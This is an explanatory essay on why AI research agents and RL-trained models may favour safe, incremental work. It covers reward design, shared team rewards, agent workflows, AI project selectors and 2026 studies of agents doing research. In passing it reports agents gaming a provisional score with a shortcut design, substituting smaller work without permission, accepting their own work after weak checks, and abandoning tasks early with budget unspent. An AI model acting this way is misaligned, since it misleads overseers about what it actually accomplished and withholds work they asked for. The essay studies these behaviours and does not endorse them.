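A second model, trained with a different algorithm, changed in the same way. Both could still complete many of the solution routes they no longer started. When Zhou and Li supplied only the first number and operation of a neglected route, the first model's success rate on such routes rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Their explanation for the narrowing is that training can reinforce only what the model tries, so a route that does slightly worse early on gets fewer attempts and fewer chances to improve.

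Asking the model for a different method did not bring back the lost routes, although changing the prompt often recovers variety after preference training. Blending part of the trained model with an earlier version increased the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy. However, all solutions to a Countdown puzzle are worth the same, so the experiment shows a loss of variety but does not show whether the model became less willing to take risks.

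Much of the damage may come from training for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, its single-attempt score on two harder tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They point out that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is already almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem can't extend the range of problems the model can solve, but it can still concentrate the model's attempts on one method. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

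They also found that some problems the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training, so a model can gain some abilities while losing others. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain for an agent that searches for information, which did better with two attempts after training than its base model did with sixteen. Earlier training may explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model that had already studied worked solutions to the same questions, but widened the range of one that had not. Pass-or-fail training therefore often narrows exploration, but it doesn't have to.

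### Rewarding the best of several attempts

One response is to train on pass@*k* itself, maximising the best reward in a set of attempts rather than the average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this preserves variety and solves more problems.

The effect on risk is weaker than the table of rewards might suggest, because it depends on whether the reward is graded. If every success counts equally, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − *r*¹⁰, where *r* is each attempt's chance of failure. This is still highest at *r* = 0, but raising *r* to 1/2 lowers the expected reward by only 0.1%, instead of by half as it would if each attempt were rewarded separately. So a pass@*k* reward almost removes the penalty for risk, but there is a reason to take risks only when better successes earn more.

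Pass@*k* does give a model a reason to vary its attempts. In the earlier example of twenty scientists, approach A had a 50% chance of working and approach B had a 20% chance, however many people tried them. A model rewarded for single attempts should always choose A, but a model rewarded for the best of ten attempts should try both. If it picked each approach half the time, only 35% of its attempts would succeed on average, but at least one of the ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Copies trained in this way could spread across approaches without competing for priority.

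Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, argue that rewarding single attempts makes models prefer conservative actions. An attempt with a good idea and a wrong final answer earns nothing, so the model learns to avoid it. They instead grouped a model's answers and gave each group the score of its best member. On maze puzzles, the variety of the model's wrong answers stayed flat under ordinary training, but grew under the new reward. On a collection of logic and other puzzles, they tested models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters:

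| Training | 7B model, single attempt | 7B model, pass@*k* | 32B model, single attempt | 32B model, pass@*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Reward for single attempts | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Reward for the best of a group | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Best of a group, then single attempts | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

The smaller model gained most, and much of its gain came from code-breaking puzzles, where it scored 1.2% after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two-stage training. The larger model already scored 95.8% on those puzzles after ordinary training, so it had little to gain from more exploration. When the researchers rewarded some wrong answers at random, the model got worse. Tolerating failure helped only when the same group of answers included a good one.

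A related objective in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raised pass@*k* above the base model's in most of the paper's experiments, even for very large *k*. Developers can therefore counteract narrowing by changing the reward, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

### Training for a single discovery

A scientist looking for a new record doesn't care how good the average attempt is. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply this to AI by continuing to train a model while it works on one problem. They warn that a model trained on average reward "can collapse to safe, high-reward actions" and neglect risky ones that might lead to a discovery. Their method maximises

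log E[*e*^(*βR*)]

where *R* is the reward for an attempt and *β* sets how strongly the best results count. When *β* is close to zero, this is equivalent to maximising the average, and as *β* grows it approaches the maximum.

Suppose one approach always earns 1, and another has a 10% chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns 0. The safe approach has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. But with *β* at 1, the safe approach scores *e*¹ = 2.7 inside the logarithm and the long shot scores 0.9 + 0.1 × *e*⁵ = 15.7, so training favours the long shot. That is the right choice if only the best of ten independent attempts matters, because the best of ten long shots earns 3.3 on average, while the best of ten safe attempts still earns 1.

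Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on problems in mathematics, programming and biology, using an open model from OpenAI. One task was to write the fastest possible program for a calculation on a graphics chip. The model made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and could start from its earlier solutions instead of from scratch. The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the running time of the best program in microseconds. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

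| Training during the search | Starting from earlier solutions | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on the best results | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions made the largest difference. The shape of the reward mattered a great deal when the model could do this, but hardly at all otherwise. Each figure comes from the best program in one run, so luck may account for some of the differences, but the gap between 1,203 and 1,986 is large, and only one of those two results beat the human record.

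*CURIO* (2026) cautions that weighting the best results too heavily may lead a model to neglect directions that look promising but currently score badly. A new approach often starts out worse than a polished old one, and grants that allow for a slow start are based on the same assumption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues partly address the problem by giving a bonus to earlier solutions that the model has rarely built on.

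Developers can use almost the same formula to make a model cautious. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) did this in *Avalon-M1* for tasks such as growing a sum of money, where losing everything ends the game. They applied the exponential weighting to the logarithm of wealth, with *β* at about 0.26. Since *e*^(*β* log *W*) equals *W*^*β*, the agent learns as if its satisfaction were roughly the fourth root of its wealth. It would choose 1 unit for certain over an even chance of 14 units or nothing, whereas the square-root scientist in earlier examples would take the gamble.

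Such caution suits an investor with a single fund better than one of a hundred research agents. Zarov and colleagues used this reward for only some of their training tasks and did not test whether the caution carried over to other tasks.

### An agent rewarded for its best result so far

The most direct evidence on research behaviour comes from Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*. They built a research agent in which one part decides what to investigate and another carries it out, then trained only the first part and called the result MIRA-AC. Its tasks included finding equations that fit data, discovering physical laws in a simulator and improving the design of neural networks.

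During training, an investigation earned a reward only if it improved on the best provisional score so far. Suppose the agent starts with a design that scores 0.3 and its next three attempts score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. The rewards are 0, 0.3 and 0. Failed attempts use up part of the research budget but don't reduce the total reward, which depends only on the best result. This is close to the best-of-ten reward, except that a single agent makes the attempts one after another and can learn from each.

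The researchers compared 400 pairs of research runs. In each pair, the trained and untrained agents worked on the same task. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the runs without being told which agent had produced them. It first assessed the agents' decisions without the final results, then used the results to judge which decisions had helped.

| Runs in which the judge found | Untrained | Trained |
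|---|---|---|
| A defensible risk that improved the final result | 139 (34.8%) | 210 (52.5%) |
| A test that distinguished between competing ideas | 67 (16.8%) | 112 (28.0%) |
| Repeated minor variants of an unproductive idea | 134 (33.5%) | 75 (18.8%) |

In one physics task, the untrained agent stopped with 14 rounds of experiments still available and scored 0.005. The trained agent scored 1.000 after varying a single property of a particle in isolation, which allowed it to tell two candidate laws apart. In a network-design task, however, the trained agent replaced the intended kind of architecture with a shortcut that raised its provisional score to 0.985. Its design was rejected in the final evaluation and scored 0, while the untrained agent kept to the original approach and scored 0.809.

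The higher risk-taking score may not mean that the trained agent took more risks. The judge counted a risk only if it paid off, so the agent could have scored higher by choosing better gambles rather than more of them. The fall in repeated minor variants doesn't have this problem, and it is consistent with the agent becoming less inclined to do safe, incremental work. But the agent's judgement didn't always improve. On network-design tasks, the share of runs in which it persisted despite contrary evidence rose from 10% to 26%.

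It is also unclear how much of the change came from the shape of the reward. Samanta and colleagues trained other versions of the agent on whether the final result passed or failed. These solved more of the equation tasks than versions trained on provisional improvements (65 against 60), but fewer of the physics tasks (6 against 10), and they won fewer of the network-design comparisons with the untrained agent (49 against 58). The two rewards differed in what they measured as well as in shape, since one used the final evaluation and the other used provisional scores. The study of behaviour covered only an agent trained on provisional scores, so it doesn't show whether pass-or-fail training makes an agent more timid.

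### When instances share a reward

An AI instance may also learn as part of a group that receives one reward for its joint result. As with human teams, splitting the reward equally need not make the group cautious. But when several learners explore at once, one learner's experiments can make another's good choice look bad.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two agents receive the same reward. A could stand for a new laboratory technique that works only if both agents adopt it, and B and C for established techniques that work together.

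| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Agent chooses B | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent chooses C | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint choice is for both agents to use A, but at the start of training each agent tries the three techniques at random. Choosing A then earns (3 − 6 − 6)/3 = −3 on average, while choosing B or C earns −2. Both agents learn to choose A less often, which makes A even worse for the other. A earns more than B or C only if the partner chooses it more than 40% of the time, so the agents settle on the established techniques and earn nothing. This is called relative overgeneralisation, and it can happen even when the agents have no fear of failure and no conflict of interest.

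Giving both agents the same model doesn't prevent it. If each copy chooses A with probability *p*, their average reward is 3*p*² − 12*p*(1 − *p*) = 15*p*² − 12*p*. This falls until *p* reaches 0.4 and then rises, so two copies that begin at one third would also learn to avoid A. They could avoid this by agreeing on a technique beforehand, since the choice would then be between rewards of 3 and 0.

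Learners can also escape by giving more weight to the best outcome of each choice than to the average, as Zhu and colleagues' do. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves a similar result for simple games in large populations, where learners who are risk-averse enough settle on the safer joint choice and those who are risk-seeking enough settle on the one with the higher payoff. Rewards that encourage one instance to take risks might therefore also help a group to coordinate on a bolder choice.

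There is little direct evidence that groups of language models fall into this trap. It is plausible that they do, because developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows are vulnerable to the trap in other settings. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) includes a game with similar payoffs. Two agents each earn 0.55 if both make a query and 0.35 if neither does, but an agent that queries alone loses 0.10. With these payoffs, querying is worthwhile only if the partner does it more than 90% of the time.

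Free-riding is another problem with shared rewards in groups of language models, and researchers have described it more often. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists it among the recurring failures in training such groups, where one agent contributes almost nothing but receives the same credit as the rest. This resembles hidden idleness more than caution. A common remedy, used in *Stronger-MAS* (2025), is to add a reward for each agent's own role to the team's reward. If the individual reward were pass or fail, it could again give agents a reason to choose easy work.

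Avalon-M1 shows that training can succeed with only a shared reward. Zarov and colleagues trained groups of up to nine copies of one model, with a chief executive that hired specialists and a message board for coordination. Every copy received the same training signal, whatever it had contributed. Over 200 training steps, average scores on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and the share of runs in which copies reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

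Being able to discuss plans may have helped these groups avoid poor joint choices. In several tasks where an attempt could earn a negative score, the researchers also excluded from training any runs that scored exactly zero, so that the model would not learn to avoid losses by doing nothing. The benchmark scores show that the groups became more capable, but not whether they passed over bolder plans that would have needed every copy to take part.

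## Instructions, budgets and workflows as sources of caution

Training gives a model its habits, but decisions made by others also shape each piece of research it does. Suppose a company uses a research agent to develop longer-lasting batteries. The developer has trained the agent's model to follow standing rules of conduct. The company writes a research brief, sets a computing budget and decides which results count as progress. If the agent has more ideas than it can test, a person or another model must choose among them. Any of these decisions could make the work more cautious, even if the model is indifferent to risk.

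### Rules about conduct

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the rules they want their models to follow. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for "a very strong default toward acting in conventional, expected ways". The passage is about ethics, and the default covers how Claude acts, while its inquiry may still reach novel and controversial conclusions. The line therefore sounds like an instruction to choose project A only when it is read out of context. Anthropic also warns that too much caution has real downsides.

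OpenAI's Model Spec has a section headed "Control and communicate side effects". Since September 2025 it has also required models working on their own to stay within an agreed scope, including limits on time and spending. These rules are meant to prevent an agent from deleting files, spending money or taking on new goals without permission.

Neither company discourages bold hypotheses, and proposing a strange explanation for battery wear harms nobody. The rules matter more when an agent wants to act on its idea. If the brief covers only the battery's electrolyte and the agent notices something odd about the separator, it should report this and ask before spending the budget on it. The research loses little if somebody answers quickly. If nobody reads the message, the agent drops the lead, whereas Fleming was free to investigate the mould.

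Rules about harm could also affect choices between harmless projects, much as ethical training made the small model in Ouyang and colleagues' experiment less likely to take financial gambles.

### Ten weeks with one agent

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) of University College Dublin studied how an agent behaves when it runs a research project for weeks. The agent had to design a neural network that classifies pictures. Networks of this type usually compare different parts of a picture with one another, but this one had to compare channels, the features that a network detects across the whole picture. A language model would have read much less about this approach, so the agent could not simply copy a familiar design.

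The agent tested one change at a time. It read its research log, proposed a change and explained why, edited the settings or code, and submitted a training run. It kept the change if the result beat the best design so far, and otherwise reverted to the previous design. In about ten weeks it tested roughly 100 hypotheses, using about 2,400 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics chip). A typical run took two and a half hours, and the longest took six days.

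| Phase | Pictures to classify | Changes kept | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 36% | 69.7% to 95.1% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to research papers | 38% | 95.1% to 96.6% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 32% | 81.3% to 83.4% |
| 3 | ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 11% | 77.7% to 77.9% |

The first change, which added a standard component, produced 21.4 of the 26.9 points gained on CIFAR-10. The last 29 hypotheses of phase 1 included only six improvements, averaging 0.17 points, and nearly all 29 were changes to settings. The agent never concluded that it had exhausted this kind of change. Safdar and Saadeldin then gave it access to research papers and changed the brief to allow new code. The share of hypotheses that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%.

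### Why "keep it if it improves" is greedy

The agent's acceptance rule makes its search greedy, so it takes any step that helps immediately and never accepts a temporary loss. Suppose the best design scores 80. Change X alone would lower the score to 78 and change Y alone would lower it to 79, but together they would raise it to 86. The agent tests and reverts X, then does the same with Y. Because every test adds one change to the best design so far, the agent never tries the two together.

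Under this rule, a failed experiment uses computing time but leaves the best design intact, so research risk isn't penalised in itself. If one change is certain to add 0.3 points and another has a 10% chance of adding 5, the riskier change adds 0.5 points on average, because the agent can discard the failures. The rule does work against ideas that make results worse before improving them. Long grants are supposed to protect such ideas, but an agent that reverts after every disappointing result abandons them.

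The rule can also make tiny changes look productive. In phase 1 the agent kept a change that raised accuracy by 0.01 points and discarded another that lowered it by the same amount. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so each decision depended on one picture. Differences that small are probably luck, but the log recorded one success and one failure.

### What the workflow doesn't explain

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's incremental behaviour to its workflow, meaning the fixed procedure, tools and acceptance rules it worked under. They point to the jump in code changes, which happened without any change to the agent. They also note that the agent made written plans to return to an earlier design if it got stuck, but the procedure gave it no real way to do so. After the move to CIFAR-100, it retried methods that had failed on the easier images.

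This evidence shows that the agent responded to its instructions and tools, but it is weaker evidence about the acceptance rule, which never changed. The agent gained access to papers along with permission to change code and a request to ground ideas in earlier research, so their effects can't be separated. The case against the rule is mainly logical, since any agent that obeys it will fail to combine two changes that hurt individually, even if they would help together. But the rule also allowed large single changes, so it doesn't explain why the agent proposed so many small ones.

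Safdar and Saadeldin attribute two habits to the model itself. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. When it searched for papers, it kept returning to a few well-known ones.

The end of phase 3 shows the first habit most clearly. After improving the design with a method adapted from Linformer, a published network, the agent proposed five variations on that method, and all of them failed. Its notes from this period included the advice to "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. It finally tried a different kind of component, which crashed at first and then failed to improve the design.

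Even these habits may not come entirely from the model. The agent had to reread its log at the start of each session, which kept recent failures in view. It also had to cite an earlier result for each idea or declare that it had none, which could favour well-known papers. In phase 3, when the brief required bold ideas, only two of the 18 hypotheses improved the design. Becoming more cautious after a failure can be a sensible response to evidence, and it is a bias only if the next bold idea was still the better bet.

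The wording of the brief mattered. Earlier versions listed several directions that the agent ignored in favour of whatever had worked recently. For phase 3, the researchers required a "bold structural hypothesis", made the agent assess how novel each proposal was and suggested five directions. The agent tried versions of all five, including some it had previously ignored.

### Scheduling bold attempts

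Safdar and Saadeldin suggest several changes to the workflow as ideas to test. The simplest is to require the agent to try a new mechanism at regular intervals, however unlikely it thinks the mechanism is to work. If every fifth experiment were a long shot with an independent 10% chance of success, a hundred experiments would include twenty long shots, and the chance of at least one success would be 88%. After a failure, the agent could return to safer experiments, but only until the next scheduled attempt.

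They also propose keeping several promising designs at once, so that a new approach has time to improve before it competes with a polished one. Some experiments could return to an earlier design or combine two ideas that had failed separately. The agent should also recheck old conclusions when the problem changes. For example, blending training pictures together reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but increased it on CIFAR-100.

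All of this comes from a single run of one agent on one problem, and a second run might have gone differently. No human researcher worked on the same problem with the same budget, and a doctoral student might also have spent 29 experiments adjusting settings. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge both limits and say a matched human comparison is the experiment most likely to strengthen or overturn their claims.

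A narrow target can still lead to results that apply beyond it. When Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce deception in models, it measured progress by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score they closed. The best method also worked on a larger model and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

### Choosing which experiments to run

An agent can usually think of ideas much faster than it can test them, and its computing budget limits how many it can run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built selectors to choose which ideas to test. They added these selectors to an existing research agent, which designs machine-learning programs by repeatedly modifying its best one. The modified agent wrote 15 candidate programs at each step, and the selector picked one to run by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

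One version of the selector read only the candidates' plans and code and the results of earlier programs. The other could also run small pilot experiments. The researchers tested both on 20 tasks, giving each attempt 24 hours on one chip. A score of 0 matches the worst agent on a task, and 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark appeared.

| How the agent chose a candidate | Average score |
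|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Selector that reads | 0.711 |
| Selector that reads and runs pilots | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best, with the extra computing free | 0.748 |

The reading selector gained about 42% of what the agent could have gained by running every candidate, and the selector with pilots gained about 70%. Both reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours. The advantage was less consistent than these averages suggest, because a random run with either selector had about a 59% chance of beating a random run without one, with the lower end of the confidence interval barely above 50%.

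### Whether selectors act like grant reviewers

These selectors might favour safe projects because of how developers measure their accuracy. Foster and colleagues tuned the reading selector's instructions by checking how often it picked the better of two candidates. Each pair counted equally, however large the difference between the two candidates. Suppose the agent's best program so far scores 0.69. Candidate A is certain to score 0.70, while candidate B has a 10% chance of scoring 0.95 and otherwise scores 0.60. A selector that always picked A would be right 90% of the time, but A adds only 0.01 to the best score, while B adds 0.026 on average. Maximising accuracy would therefore favour A, just as a pass-or-fail reward favours likely successes.

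Foster and colleagues defined the better candidate in each pair as the one that eventually led to the highest score, which should reward slow starters. However, the pairs came from earlier runs in which the agent had put most of its effort into programs that did well immediately, so slow starters had fewer chances to improve, as the researchers acknowledge. A funder would make the same mistake if it supported only scientists with early results and then concluded that early results predict success.

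Selectors also chose correctly more often when they mentioned earlier results in their reasoning (68.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% when they didn't). They were less accurate when they discussed the design of the network (64.7%, compared with 67.3% when they didn't). Ideas with no precedent are therefore likely to be the hardest for these selectors to judge. The pilots had only five minutes by default, so they could also miss an approach whose advantage appears only after long training.

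Other features make these selectors less like a cautious panel. An automatic search for better instructions began with a prompt to dismiss any candidate with a bug and ended with one to accept fixable bugs, consider novelty and weigh a candidate's potential against the difficulty of achieving it. Accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.0%, so accepting fixable bugs at least did no harm. When three models were combined, weighing their arguments in a fourth judgement also worked slightly better (69.4%) than taking a vote (68.0%). A grant panel would be doing something similar if it listened to the two enthusiasts for a bold proposal instead of looking for consensus.

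A mistake is also much less serious for a selector than for a funder. A bad choice wastes some computing time, and the agent can then try something else. Foster and colleagues measured how well the chosen programs performed, so it is unclear whether the selectors passed over bolder ones.

The agent that ran the pilots was cautious in a different way. It often left much of its time unused, and when told to continue, it mostly adjusted the settings of experiments it had already run. In response, Foster and colleagues told it that it had 2,700 seconds when it really had 300, and had another model suggest the most informative next experiment. The agent gained nothing by leaving time unused, so its behaviour may have been closer to the idleness in Gross and Bergstrom's model than to a fear of failure.

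### How good AI selectors are

Foster and colleagues' selectors compared programs with measurable results, but many research proposals produce none for years, if ever. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models could predict which proposals experienced AI safety researchers would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and saw a clear difference in quality.

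The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Those two are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability did not ensure good judgement of proposals. But the test used only 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

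A model that selects projects little better than by guessing isn't necessarily cautious. It would choose long shots and safe projects almost at random, which might be bolder than a grant panel that systematically marks down novel proposals. To find out whether models lean towards safe work, we need to look at the pattern of their choices.

Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was easier to complete, then compared the answers with the choices that models and researchers had made. The researchers tended to choose the proposals that models rated as more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own choices had little or no relationship to these ratings, with correlations between −0.22 and 0.12. This suggests that the models could recognise the novelty that researchers favoured but didn't favour it themselves.

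The models leaned towards the proposal that models rated as harder to complete, about as much as the researchers did. This is evidence against a simple fear of failure, although the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences.

The models had a stronger bias towards proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt. Like the researchers, they were instructed not to focus on this, but they often did. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question. A selector with this bias might reject the best idea in a batch because it went beyond the brief. Combined with a rule about staying within scope, the bias could keep an agent working on the electrolyte even when the separator looked more promising.

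The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed.

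Similarly, *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) suggests that AI judges may reproduce people's average scores without reliably separating strong proposals from weak ones. Models do much better when they can learn from results. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a fixed problem and had them design a series of experiments, while a separate agent wrote the code. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts to reach the same score.

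Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A principal would make good use of these strengths by choosing the question and leaving the experiments to an agent, but the agent's work could then be no bolder than that question.

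### What laboratories want

The companies that build AI models also help direct AI research agents, and some former employees say these companies have themselves become too cautious. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January 2026 to pursue types of research that Tworek described as hard to do there. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company, told the Financial Times that Meta's product teams had chosen safe, proven ideas over new ones when under pressure to move faster.

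In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's focus on ChatGPT had contributed to the departure of several senior researchers. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said that long-term, foundational research remained central to the company, still used most of its computing power and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves.

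Both accounts could be true. Long-term research may still be incremental, and a company can support hundreds of small, unusual projects but refuse to risk its largest training run on any of them. That refusal could be sensible, since one enormous run concentrates the risk that many small projects would spread. The people involved also have their own interests. Researchers who leave to pursue an idea will naturally think their old employer undervalued it, and an executive has to recruit their replacements.

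These statements show that some senior researchers felt commercial pressure, but not how many promising long shots the companies turned down. Finding out would require the companies' records of which projects they rejected and how they divided computing among the rest. Laboratories could keep such records for AI agents quite easily, because the software can save every rejected idea. They could then run a random sample of those ideas to see how many should have been accepted.

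## What AI research agents do in practice

Companies seldom publish the ideas their agents rejected, but several studies from the second half of 2026 describe what agents did when given hours or days to work on a research problem. Most of the work was incremental. In the same months, though, other AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which doesn't fit the view that AI researchers are timid or short of ideas.

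### Ambitious ideas, dropped early

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on research questions with no score to improve, taken from two unpublished papers. One question was how to control the personality that a language model adopts, and the other was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving a new kind of data. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if for a leading machine-learning conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

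Each agent started with its most ambitious hypothesis, and the human authors said these early ideas resembled their own. But the agents tested them on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them when the tests failed. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. David Africa, who co-wrote the paper on personality, noticed that the agent replaced each hypothesis it gave up with a narrower and duller one.

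The agents had shown the same haste in pilot runs, so the researchers had added a rule against starting to write in the first 48 hours, but a subordinate agent could waive it if it judged that they had explored enough. In the project on personality, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.

Weak tests can make an agent's work look timid even if the agent isn't averse to risk. Suppose an ambitious idea has a 10% chance of being right, and a small experiment would detect a real effect 30% of the time and give a false alarm 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the idea still has a 7.6% chance of being right, so the agent has learned very little. If the experiment could detect a real effect 90% of the time, finding nothing would lower the chance to 1.2%. An agent that treats a null result from either experiment as a refutation, and starts with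 its boldest idea, will discard its ideas in order of ambition and end up with the least ambitious one.

Other habits look more like caution or idleness. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The instructions may have contributed, because they required a paper and gave no option to report failure, so a paper about a negative result was the safest way to comply. But given an extra day at the end, one agent took a risk and spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed.

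Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent most of its $3,000 trying one hypothesis after another and had little left to properly test the one it finally chose. Its paper made no new contribution either.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

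### Small adjustments to a good result

Agents also narrow their work when they do have a score to improve. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) chose 20 published tests of machine learning in science, such as forecasting carbon in ecosystems and finding dead trees in images. They gave four agents the best published model for each test, eight graphics chips and 12 hours. At least one agent beat the published result on every test. Average gains ranged from 4.4% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

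Nearly all the gains came from standard engineering, such as changing how fast the model learns or making it larger. The agents had varied ideas early in a run, but once something worked, they tended to try every combination of settings around it or pool the predictions of several trained models. For example, an agent might find a helpful component in the first hour and spend the rest of the run tuning the model around it. The agent in the Dublin study did much the same with its image classifier. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, similarly describes fully autonomous agents as having a "limited ideation radius" and searching short-sightedly for the next improvement.

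*Into the Unknown* (2026) reports related faults in nine agents working on open scientific problems, based on the records of 64 submissions. In 34 submissions, the agent was too slow to abandon a failing approach, and in 21 it replaced the required work with something smaller without permission. The most common fault, in 58 submissions, was that the agent accepted its own work after inadequate checks. This is carelessness rather than caution, and a careless agent could accept a bold claim as easily as a modest one.

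Tuning is a reasonable plan for an agent with 12 hours and a score that rises with every small gain. The agents that narrowed their work to tuning in these runs were therefore conservative only if bolder work would have achieved more.

### A society of 936 agents

The largest study of AI research agents so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint that Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released in November 2026. In the study, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks, mostly to study small language models (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). People set the topics and budgets, and the agents did the research, wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work.

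The agents often corrected themselves. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents announced a total of 32 corrections to their own work before publishing it, although nobody had required any. Another agent audited its own submission after an editor's warning, found that answers had leaked into its test and withdrew the paper. An AI instance has little reputation to lose by withdrawing a paper, whereas a human scientist might hesitate because it can damage theirs.

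New ideas were much rarer. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of their 125 main studies on it, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, measure or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. In 11% of the agents' studies, the proposed solution beat the best existing one, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a fault in a test the agents had built themselves.

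This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, while the agents' studies had not been screened in this way. In a separate comparison with 202 human preprints, two AI judges rated the human work only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a 10-point scale. That figure is also uncertain, because AI judges' novelty ratings agreed poorly with scientists' ratings in Bao and colleagues' study.

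Fear of failure probably doesn't explain the shortage of new ideas. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, so an agent lost little by testing an idea that turned out to be wrong, and only 22.6% of the studies supported their main hypothesis. But equal credit also gives an agent little reason to prefer a possible discovery to a quick negative result. Similarly, in Gross and Bergstrom's model, a flat reward gives scientists only a weak reason to choose the best project.

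In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring, even without competing for credit. Human scientists crowd together partly because an important problem offers a large prize, but these agents seem to have treated a good early score as a sign of where to work.

### Famous problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence of bold results comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved during a wave of AI results in the six months to December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

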